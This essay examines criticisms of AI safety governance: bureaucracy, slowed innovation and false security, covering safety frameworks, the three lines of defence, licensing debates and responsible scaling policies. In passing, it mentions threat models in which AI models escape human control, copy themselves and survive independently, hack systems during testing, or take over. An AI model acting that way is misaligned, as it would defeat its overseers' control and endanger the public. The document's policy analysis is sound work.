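# The costs of AI safety governance: bureaucracy, slowed innovation and false security

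## What AI safety governance is and the three charges against it

AI safety governance is the set of policies, job roles, reviews, audits and laws that companies and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. These harms range from help with building biological weapons to AI systems that escape human control. In internal governance, a company that builds AI writes rules for itself, assigns people to apply them, and appoints others to check compliance. External governance comes from outside the company, through laws, regulators, technical standards and independent audits. Most of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

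The central document of internal governance is the safety framework, a published policy in which a frontier developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Its core rules take an if-then form. If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, for example at planning a cyberattack, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored each one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

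Frameworks also name the people who apply and check the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of directors, can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk controls work and who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Microsoft's framework falls under the company's independent internal audit, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would look at the AI risks themselves or only at whether staff had followed procedure. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

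G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. California's SB 53, a transparency law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined if they break it.

Critics complain that AI safety governance is bureaucratic, slows innovation, and makes people feel safer than they are. None of these complaints is unique to AI. Banks have faced the same ones about their risk controls since the financial crisis, and some of the most detailed proposals for AI companies borrow the model that banks use.

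### The three lines of defence

The three lines of defence model divides responsibility for risk within an organisation. Its origins are unclear, but banking supervisors proposed something similar in 1999, and the model spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply it.

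The first line consists of the people who make the product. At an AI lab, these are the researchers and engineers, along with the research leads and executives accountable for the work. Managing the risk is their job because they are closest to it. They look for ways a model could do harm, estimate how likely and how bad each would be, and try to reduce the risk, for instance by training the model further or restricting who may use it.

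The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff. They help engineers with things engineers often do not know, such as what the law requires or how to organise a good adversarial test. They also monitor the engineers and challenge them.

Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management, checks the work of the engineers and the risk staff, and reports to the board. Schuett argues that non-executive directors need it because they work part-time and get most of their information about the company from the executives they oversee. Outside auditors and regulators add a further check.

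Most large companies in other industries say they work this way. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. When he wrote, he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted the model as such, though the big technology companies appeared to have internal audit teams.

Each line of defence needs staff, meetings and paperwork, and some of the work is done twice. Schuett reports the criticism that extra layers may reduce risk but also reduce efficiency. In *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, financial dealers complained that placing risk controllers inside the first line had been costly and had left it top-heavy. FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, listed "excessive duplication", siloed knowledge and disputes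 over accountability among the model's side effects in its *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023).

Advice on governing AI can also add bureaucracy. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) criticizes a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven separate oversight structures for AI, including an ethics committee, a reputation response team and a body to oversee innovation labs. This is only one white paper, and it isn't specifically about frontier developers, but the critique describes it as similar to many others. A product that needs decisions from several such bodies has to wait for each of them, and the complaint about slowed innovation starts with this delay.

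The complaint about false security is more about how information moves. The risk staff see only what the engineers choose to show them, and may not realise it. Suppose the engineers leave out a worrying test result. The risk staff approve the model on incomplete evidence, the auditors confirm that the risk staff followed their procedure, and the board hears that three groups examined the model and found nothing wrong, when only the engineers had examined it.

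Shared responsibility makes this worse. Engineers can relax a little because there is a risk team, and the risk team can relax because there are auditors. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He also summarises four weaknesses described in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015). Front-line staff have had incentives to put profit ahead of caution, risk staff sit too close to the people making the profit and often lack the expertise to challenge them, and the quality of an audit depends on the individual auditors. The shortage of expertise is probably worst in AI, where the people who best understand a new model tend to be the ones who built it.

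The harshest verdict came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the banks after the crisis and the LIBOR rate-rigging scandal. It found that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and that much of the system had become "a box-ticking exercise", with staff following processes and nobody exercising judgement (quoted in Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?*). According to the first volume of its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), this happened partly because the lines had blurred and front-line staff, whose pay depended on revenue, had more standing than the people who checked them.

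Yet the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted the three lines properly separated rather than scrapped, with more authority for the controllers and named directors personally responsible for protecting their independence. It also warned that reorganisation alone was very unlikely to be enough.

### Whether the model reduces risk

Schuett similarly thinks that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but do not put the model as a whole in question. He notes that practitioners have improved it over the years, and that the rival versions with four or five lines are less popular and may only complicate matters. Critics also charge that internal auditors arrive too late or side with management, which he attributes mainly to how a company sets up the function and whom it hires. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, since any failure can count as bad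 implementation.

He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk to an acceptable level, or even whether it gives boards a more accurate picture of the risks they run. Arndorfer and Minto had also noted that there was little systematic analysis of how the design of internal controls affects corporate governance.

The limited research available concerns internal audit on its own. One study surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared business units within the same company. Managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater decline in risk than managers whose units had not. An audit that removed a danger and one that only reassured people could both produce this result. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. This evidence is stronger, but fraud is a far more familiar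 problem than the unexpected abilities of a new AI model.

The track record does not settle the question either, so the model remains untested. Scandals at banks with three lines of defence are weak evidence against it, and companies' continued use of it is weak evidence in its favour. Schuett points out that poor implementation could also explain the scandals, and habit the continued use. Better evidence may be slow to come, because nobody can run a randomised trial on the structure of large companies, and firms implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare. Even good results from banking might not carry over to AI companies, which devote far more of their effort to research.

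### The charges in a form that evidence can bear on

Bureaucracy is effort spent on procedures that add little safety, so a large effort alone does not prove the charge. Schuett distinguishes ineffective risk management, which leaves the risk too high, from "inadequate" risk management, where the company could have had the same result with fewer resources. Either would support the charge, but showing either requires knowing how safety would change if the company dropped the procedure or used fewer resources for it, which a count of committees doesn't show. Two teams that test the same model for the same danger are duplicating work, but the second may catch what the first missed, and Schuett advises companies to err towards too much coverage where catastrophe is possible.

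Slowed innovation covers delays, abandoned products and companies deterred from entering the market. It is separate from compliance cost, which is the staff time and money spent on meeting a rule. A developer can spend little on meeting a rule and still lose six months waiting for approval, and a start-up that never launches has no compliance budget to measure. Testing this charge means comparing what companies built under a rule with what they would have built without it, and the latter can only be estimated. It also matters what was delayed. If testers use an extra week to find a serious flaw, the delay has served the rule's purpose.

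False security is confidence in safety greater than the evidence supports. To show it, a critic has to establish both what a test or audit found and what people took it to mean. An accident after a clean audit doesn't prove the charge, because auditors can do sound work and disclose that some risk remains. The charge holds where the audit covered less than its readers believed. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, which it has since replaced, Anthropic promised a review by outsiders roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Someone who didn't know about that limit, and heard only that independent reviewers had examined Anthropic's safety policy, could easily think the review had covered outcomes too.

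A governance measure can be open to one of these charges but not another. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's internal validation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that in hospitals the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The validation was too light to count as excessive red tape, but it inspired more confidence than it deserved.

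Conversely, an audit team with enough staff, access to unreleased models and the ability to report directly to the board would be expensive and might delay a launch. If it found a flaw that the engineers had missed, the charge of bureaucracy would fail, even if the audit had delayed the launch.

Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse. Adding checks to guard against false security raises costs, while removing them to save money can leave a company with a written framework that nobody verifies. A single rule can harm companies in different ways if a large developer treats it as a form to fill in while a small one cannot afford to comply and stays out of the market.

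People who weigh these charges usually take one of three positions. Some hold that safety rules sacrifice too much innovation for the risks they address. *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, in The National Interest, ties this view to the fear of losing ground to America's adversaries. Others take the risks very seriously but expect governance to make them worse. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* predicts that misdirected rules will reduce the effort that goes into useful safety work. Defenders such as Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, admit that oversight adds friction but argue that it is justified.

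## The case that safety rules cost too much innovation

People who think safety rules sacrifice too much innovation usually start from permissionless innovation, the principle that anyone may build and release a new technology without government permission, while courts and regulators deal with harms after they occur. They contrast it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

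Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, has argued against the precautionary principle for years. He asks readers to imagine officials telling ships' captains never to leave port, in the name of safety. He concedes that the "opportunity cost of inaction can be hard to quantify", but expects progress and prosperity to suffer wherever a society applies the principle rigidly. In December 2026, the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* quoted him in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had told the Senate that he would rather be safe than sorry on AI. The libertarian think tank argued that a government approval system would eliminate "not only worst-case scenarios but best-case scenarios as well".

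The early internet, a common example of permissionless innovation, had legal help. Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* notes that Section 230, a US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and that generative AI has no equivalent.

A person can hold this view and still expect AI to be dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI-assisted bioweapons research is "a real threat model, obviously". Yet he thinks a democratic government is meant to react to problems rather than act before they arise.

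The US administration has not kept to the permissionless principle. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). As of December 2026, mandatory testing of advanced models was still only a proposal, so the administration was intervening case by case under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, with no standing approval system.

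Six arguments support the permissionless view, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### Fixed costs and small entrants

Part of the cost of meeting a rule does not depend on a company's size. Every company needs someone to read the law, write the documents it requires and answer the regulator. If this work costs $1 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 10%. Some start-ups then give up or never begin, and the established companies face fewer rivals.

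In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that a large company has the resources to comply but that it "might be harder for a smaller company getting started". Nick Gillespie recalled the remark in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026, in an article that calls the new AI regulation self-serving. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) similarly argues that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation because he can shape it better than upstart competitors can. Whether or not that is his motive, a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

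The argument works only if the rule covers small companies and those companies would have been serious competitors without it. SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework, so an ordinary start-up does not have to. It is also doubtful that small companies would have competed seriously on the most capable models, which most companies cannot afford to train.

The argument that rules burden small developers more than large ones is more plausible in other cases. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* cites the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people. Its penalties of up to $25,000 would hurt a hobbyist making a free game far more than a large studio. The argument would fail for a particular rule if start-ups kept entering the market at the old rate after it took effect, or if they spent no larger a share of revenue on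 compliance than big companies did.

### Howard's argument about concentrated power

Howard (2023) takes the worry about incumbents much further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He criticizes a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their developers.

He begins with the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a computer, a pen or an AI model, will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee has to keep the model itself away from the public and let people use it only through a limited service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff keep the full model and can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so their lead over everyone else grows. Licensing makes that lead harder to close, because a newcomer needs permission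 before building anything as good as the best existing model.

Howard doesn't expect the restriction to keep dangerous people out, either. A model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and in 2023 he put the price of training one from scratch at about $100 million, which most governments and many corporations could afford. The law-abiding public would be left without access, including academics who might otherwise find threats and build defences. He thinks the resulting imbalance of power could destroy society.

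This argument is right only if openness helps defenders more than attackers. Howard's evidence comes largely from open-source software and cybersecurity, where many outsiders find and fix flaws. Programmers can often fix a software flaw quickly, but nobody can quickly fix the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

For Howard's argument against licensing to hold, licensing must also be an important cause of the concentration of power in a few companies. Yet Howard notes that OpenAI already offered GPT-4 only through a controlled service in 2023, even though no licensing law required it. He also lists other forces that favour large companies, such as Google's data and its own chips. If the same few companies pull ahead in countries with and without licensing, then licensing is not what concentrates power, but it could still make their position harder to challenge.

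### Losses nobody sees

When an approved product hurts people, the victims can be identified, and journalists ask who approved it. Patients who die because a regulator delayed a drug do not know that it would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too often, even where delay kills more people than haste would.

Reason magazine offers the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and credits it with cutting prediction times from years to hours and the cost of early-stage drug discovery by 30 to 70 percent. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute says AlphaFold exists because researchers "were free to release and iterate on imperfect models in the open". He believes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI, would have discouraged such experiments. In *Cochrane's Law*,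 Sooran quotes the economist John Cochrane on older cases, including the 1970s nuclear rules, which Cochrane blames for worsening climate change.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence than Barkley suggests. Researchers built it without such a law, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped under one. A plaintiff would have had to persuade a court that a protein-prediction tool was unreasonably dangerous, but fear of a lawsuit can deter even people who would win in court.

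Prevented disasters, like lost benefits, are invisible. If a safety test stops a model that would have helped someone build a weapon, the people who would have died never find out, and the tester gets no credit. The argument therefore holds only if regulators neglect lost benefits more than averted harms.

If regulators often approved products too early, or gave way when companies complained, that would be evidence against the argument that they are too cautious because the harm from delay is hard to see. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI are a small example, since officials dropped them within weeks. A delay to a finished model is visible because the model has a powerful company behind it and customers waiting. The argument is stronger for products that nobody has yet tried to build.

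### Rules written too early

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, criticises proposals for a federal AI agency, for licences and for an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. He complains that such proposals often fail to specify the problem or explain how the remedy would work. He calls this approach "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase he borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, for rules that officials adopt before they understand a problem or even know that there is one. Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* objected on similar grounds to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which went beyond commissioning a study even though the field was still developing rapidly.

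A safety rule has to define what counts as dangerous. With a young technology that definition is partly a guess, so the rule may burden harmless products and miss harmful ones. In a Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen makes this case against requiring AI systems to be proven harmless before they are licensed. He argues that their future uses are hard to predict, that few officials have any expertise in AI, and that it would have been unwise to require such proof for the printing press.

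Waiting helps only if regulators learn enough in the meantime and the harm done by waiting is bearable. *Innovation Inundation*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, describes how much time financial regulators once had. Money market funds took years to become important to the financial system, and regulators approved exchange-traded funds individually for decades before writing a general rule. If a technology changes every few months, a regulator who waits to understand it may write a rule for systems that nobody uses any more. Broughel partly accepts this point, since he counts governance failing to keep pace with AI among the risks.

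How much a regulator needs to know also depends on the rule. Setting a technical limit takes detailed knowledge of the technology, while requiring companies to publish their own safety plans takes much less. The argument would be weaker if an early rule still fitted the technology years later, or if there were a serious accident of the kind that a rejected proposal was meant to prevent.

### Whether rules only accumulate

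Bad early rules do more harm when governments are slow to repeal them, as Cowen expects them to be. In a post of 22 October 2026, which EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports, he argued that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. He concluded that governments can leave AI lightly regulated for now, because "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". EconoTimes points out that he offered no data and did not define how much oversight would be too much.

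Rules may well last, because officials build careers on administering them and companies that have already paid to comply may not want new rivals to escape the cost. Rules can also pile up from state to state. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares separate state AI laws to the tolls on the medieval Rhine, where ships had to stop repeatedly to pay.

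Even if rules do last, Cowen's argument is also flawed because it treats too little regulation now and too much later as errors that offset each other. That might be true of ordinary harms, such as some extra fraud today and slower product development in twenty years. But if light regulation now permits a catastrophe, strict rules afterwards cannot undo it.

In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, New York softened its RAISE Act on frontier developers before the law took effect, and Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development when it issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. These changes contradict the claim that rules only accumulate. McLaughlin also discusses Idaho, Virginia and British Columbia as places that deregulated successfully.

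The weaker claim, that governments seldom repeal rules, still holds. The EU and New York changed their laws without abolishing them, and a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. A fairer test would count how many AI rules had become lighter after ten years in force. Ramzanali and Lenhart see the opposite of accumulating rules in US technology policy, where they argue that the government spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technologies instead of passing suitable ones.

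### Developers who go elsewhere

Cowen (2026), in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, warns that America's enemies will not slow AI down even if the US government does. Townhall says the same about China. If the US has stricter rules, companies may move to a country with laxer ones, or rivals already there may overtake them.

A company can escape a safety rule by moving only if the rule depends on where the company operates. If the rule covers everyone who sells in a market, the company would have to give up its customers there. The country with laxer rules must also have enough chips, electricity, investment and skilled people. If OpenAI and Anthropic left California and gave SB 53 as the reason, that would support the argument that safety rules drive companies away. If they stayed, that would be only weak evidence against the argument, because SB 53 requires less than a licence would.

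A rival country can overtake domestic companies only if a safety rule delays them by more than their lead and the rival does not adopt similar rules. Townhall cites US limits on technology sales to China, arguing that China then developed its own technology and began selling it worldwide. But those limits cut China off from American products, which a domestic safety test does not do.

In the summer of 2026, Cowen wrote that a friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and that his answer was "Not much". If he is right, safety rules cannot slow the world's progress in AI much, which weakens the argument from unseen losses. The rules could still affect which country leads and how soon people get to use the products.

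### Rules on models and rules on uses

Opponents of AI safety rules differ over which rules they oppose. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, wants legislators to try existing law first. Reason would hold the people who misuse AI responsible rather than the companies that made it, as it would with firearms. Broughel is more open to new rules, but only if current law is inadequate and the market has substantially failed.

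Howard accepts a good deal of regulation, as long as it applies to how AI is used. He supports the EU's approach to high-risk applications, wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks and audits before some of those connections. His arguments against licensing therefore cannot fairly be used against a law on AI in hospitals. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise opposes restrictions on what companies may release, and recommends that governments invest in society's resilience to misuse instead. It warns that governments that neglect this may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

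Rules on how AI is used are not necessarily less burdensome than rules on models, because they can apply to every hospital, bank and employer that adopts AI, while a rule on frontier models applies to a handful of companies. The EU has since postponed some of its rules, including the high-risk rules that Howard praised when they were proposed.

Howard prefers rules on the use of models to rules on their development because, he claims, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", since a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models throughout development, including in tests that sometimes give the models software tools and access to other computers. A model skilled at hacking could do damage during such a test, before its release. Howard's distinction suits harms that depend on where a system is installed, such as a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, much better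 than harms that a model could cause from its developer's own computers.

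## The case that safety governance can leave AI less safe

Other critics care mainly about preventing a catastrophe, and doubt that certain rules and policies make one less likely. Some expect government rules to pull people away from the work that reduces danger. Others think companies' voluntary policies reassure legislators and the public without controlling the danger, and want strict laws instead.

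### Four ways that rules could misdirect safety work

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through four short stories about a future with heavy AI regulation. Some of the stories are mutually exclusive, but the author strongly expects more than one of the patterns they describe to appear if heavy regulation passes.

In the first story, Alice works on the safety team of a company that needs a regulator's approval to launch a model. The model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which breaks the regulator's equity rules. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She is worried about abilities that nobody has fully explored, and the rules were written before an important new technique was developed. Her manager says he will fire her if she works on anything except the approval.

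The rule makes AI less safe here only if Alice would otherwise have spent the time on something better, and that is uncertain. She had searched for the danger for two months and a colleague for one, and neither had found anything. Her manager's boss had been losing patience for weeks and might well have ended the search without any regulator. Still, people who can do this kind of work are scarce, so a rule that prescribes the wrong tests could use up much of a safety team's time. A rule that lets the company choose its tests carries less of this risk, but gives it more room to choose easy ones.

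In the second story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The regulator keeps refusing, while large AI labs and defence contractors get permission through a mostly pre-filled web form. Officials know these companies and wrote the form with their kind of request in mind. One character says it was a mistake to expect the agency to pursue safety just because Congress created it for that purpose, since it has procedures rather than goals. The author offers a real parallel in US environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable projects.

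This problem arises when researchers need permission before they start. Unlike a publication law such as SB 53, a licensing system could block a small group's experiment, unless it exempted safety research or projects that use little computing power.

In the third story, a frightening film leads the US to shut down its AI labs. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on weak systems in the meantime turns out to be useless. The author doesn't think these exact events are likely.

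People who want much stricter controls share part of this worry. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that he would have the whole world pause AI development if it were up to him, but feared a partial pause in which many researchers went elsewhere. He also feared a ban on large training runs that let companies keep improving their chips and algorithms, because progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended. Even so, he thought, with very low confidence, that a US moratorium with broad public support would probably be good even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously the US took the threat. He expected harm from a pause by executive order that was patchily enforced and had a good chance of being cancelled by the next president. Whether a national ban backfires may therefore depend a good deal on whether other countries expect it to last.

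The last story describes the effects of a law that banned training powerful models without a licence. Useful open models, which anyone could download and modify, became illegal, and three AI companies came to dominate the economy. Howard's argument about concentrated power makes much of the same case, but the story adds that safety research suffered, because outsiders could no longer study open models to learn how to steer them. One character remarks sarcastically that having only a few powerful companies makes coordination easier. The point is stronger than the story suggests, because a government can inspect three companies more easily than three hundred, and three can more easily agree to slow down. But a mistake or abuse by any of the three would matter far more.

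All four stories involve a required approval, a licence or a ban, so they are warnings about proposals more than descriptions of current US law.

### What research ethics boards show

For readers who doubt that safety laws would misdirect effort on a large scale, one writer offers a comparison with institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects in the US before it begins. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) describes researchers' complaint that review becomes a burden when it adds costs without adding protection. Many of the same researchers strongly support having the boards.

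*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study of healthcare improvement through the boards of 14 institutions. Thirteen boards carried out separate reviews. Twelve used a faster procedure and two held a full board meeting, and 11 required documented consent from participants. Approval took an average of only 14 days, but local researchers had first needed an average of 45 days to submit the study, so measuring only the boards' time would miss most of the delay. Patel and colleagues thought the slow submissions might be due to unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations.

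Researchers still argue about how much the boards slow medicine down. Pearce's main evidence, in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), is a project that cut review time from 63 days to 18.8. He considers this direct proof that boards cause delay and that the delay is avoidable. That is a fair reading of the times, but they don't measure whether the quicker reviews protected participants equally well. His opponent, Min-Fu Tsan, argues that a 2018 US rule requiring a single board for federally funded studies at several sites has solved the problem of duplicate reviews. Pearce replies with later studies in which the rule shifted the burden or even increased it.

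Much less is known about what the boards achieve. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of boards the health department oversees at about 2,300. One of the department's agencies aims to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year. The two agencies responsible had not assessed how effective the boards were, according to the report, as quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*.

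The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than intended. A safety review can consume much effort for decades while nobody checks whether it works, and an AI regulator could easily end up the same way. But nothing in these studies suggests that the boards made research more dangerous for participants, which a parallel to Alice's story would require. Pearce believes that the boards cause more deaths than they prevent, but he is counting patients who die waiting for new treatments, which is the argument from unseen losses again. AI could turn out worse than medicine in one respect. If the few people able to find dangerous behaviour in a model also have to fill in the forms, paperwork directly reduces the time they spend looking for it.

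### Responsible scaling policies against ordinary risk management

The argument about unearned confidence began with a dispute in October 2023. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the month before. ARC Evals was helping to develop the idea, and its *Responsible scaling practices* recommended that the industry adopt safety frameworks of this kind. People in the debate called any company's version an RSP.

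simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared RSPs with the practice of other dangerous industries. The author had worked on AI standards for about ten months alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices. In ordinary risk management, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, and adds protections until the total falls below the limit. After that it keeps monitoring, and reports the remaining risk to the people exposed to it. US regulators, for example, require a reactor design to keep the estimated frequency of damage to the core to once in 10,000 years.

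RSPs skip the first step, because they limit what a model can do without saying how much risk those limits leave. ARC Evals had suggested that a model would cross a threshold for biological weapons if it let most people with a life sciences degree do as well as specialists with doctorates. simeon_c asked why it should be most of them, and whether 10% would be fine. Nobody can answer that without a stated level of acceptable risk. Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Its policy likewise called it "unlikely" that such a model could survive on its own in the outside world. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, so if a model did survive on its own, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

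The next complaint is that RSPs have no method for finding dangers their writers did not think of. simeon_c points to Chernobyl, where engineers had not believed such an accident was possible. A developer following an RSP may test carefully whether a model can help with weapons, yet miss a danger that arises when several modest abilities combine.

RSPs may also contain what simeon_c calls a "white knight clause", which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it believes less careful rivals would otherwise do so first. The company would have to justify this to its board, its staff and the government. But every developer thinks it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

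simeon_c asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1%, and some went as high as 5%. If that is right, the critique argues, the word "responsible" misleads policymakers, and "Voluntary Safety Commitments" would be a more honest name.

These figures come from an informal poll of acquaintances and can't be checked against any accident record. The proposal as a whole has the same problem. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged because they understand how reactors fail. Nobody understands AI models that well, and a precise number based on guesswork could itself create false security. simeon_c answers that nuclear engineers also had few failures to learn from when they started making such estimates in the 1970s, and that they improved with practice. A published estimate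 at least gives outsiders something definite to dispute. simeon_c also concedes that the international risk standards offered in the critique as a better starting point are weak, and that experts from the medical device industry consider them extremely weak.

Defenders often said that the first RSPs were only a starting point and that companies would make them more ambitious later. simeon_c asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years. Two years later, Stelling and colleagues applied much the same criteria and still gave every framework a low score. Anthropic has since removed its pledge to pause. Neither fact rules out improvement in other parts of the policies, but they show little sign of the promised rise in ambition.

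### The defence in 2023

The best-known defenders of RSPs agreed with much of this. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another advocate who had helped refine the idea, estimated that a very good RSP could cut risk perhaps tenfold, but granted that the remaining risk might be too large for scaling to be called responsible and that the name could give "a false sense of security".

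They supported RSPs because they thought a better policy was out of reach. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what would justify a pause later. Someone who thinks the danger is far-fetched loses little by promising to stop if a test proves otherwise. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic research scientist who had helped draft the company's policy, added that companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. It also complained that campaigners for a pause rarely said what would end it, whereas an RSP can.

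The post then set out a route to binding law. Companies would voluntarily commit to stop at certain levels of ability, governments would turn those commitments into regulation, and eventually no developer could build a model capable of taking over without showing an understanding of the model's inner workings. The voluntary commitments come first because governments find it easy to act when most companies have accepted a standard and a few are racing ahead.

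simeon_c expected the opposite. Companies would lobby for the weak version on the grounds that anything stronger would hurt innovation, and legislators would accept it because they couldn't tell it from a strong one. The difference lies in technical details that RSPs do not express as levels of risk.

Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, said that politicians and investors were already responding to their case by telling them that most of the AI safety community accepted a way to keep building. They blamed advocates of responsible scaling policies who privately wanted a halt but praised the policies in public, and called this lying. A commenter replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. This answers the accusation of lying if the person is open about preferring $20, as Karnofsky was about preferring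 a pause. But it doesn't address the political effect, because a legislator may still hear only about the $15.

### Whether voluntary policies crowd out law

Karnofsky had considered the danger that governments would settle for RSPs. He reasoned that if the public strongly supported strict rules, politicians would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If it did not, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be better than nothing. He treated public support for strict rules as fixed, but critics argue that RSPs reduce it.

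Experiments on environmental policy suggest that voluntary safety measures by AI companies could weaken support for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that hearing about companies' fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less keen on tougher regulation. Companies may even intend this. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies that do somewhat more than the law requires signal that they have the problem under control and that onerous rules are unnecessary.

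The effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This fits the Anthropic researcher's expectation that governments will act against a reckless minority. But the advocates wanted every lab to adopt an RSP, and the experiments suggest that demand for legislation falls just as they approach that goal, so their plan could undermine itself. A little over a year after the idea appeared, *The current state of RSPs* listed Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as having something like an RSP, and several other companies as committed to following.

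An experiment about pollution can't settle what legislatures will do about AI. Several passed AI laws after companies had adopted RSPs, so RSPs did not end the demand for law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write the kind of document that companies had been producing voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also rely on written company frameworks.

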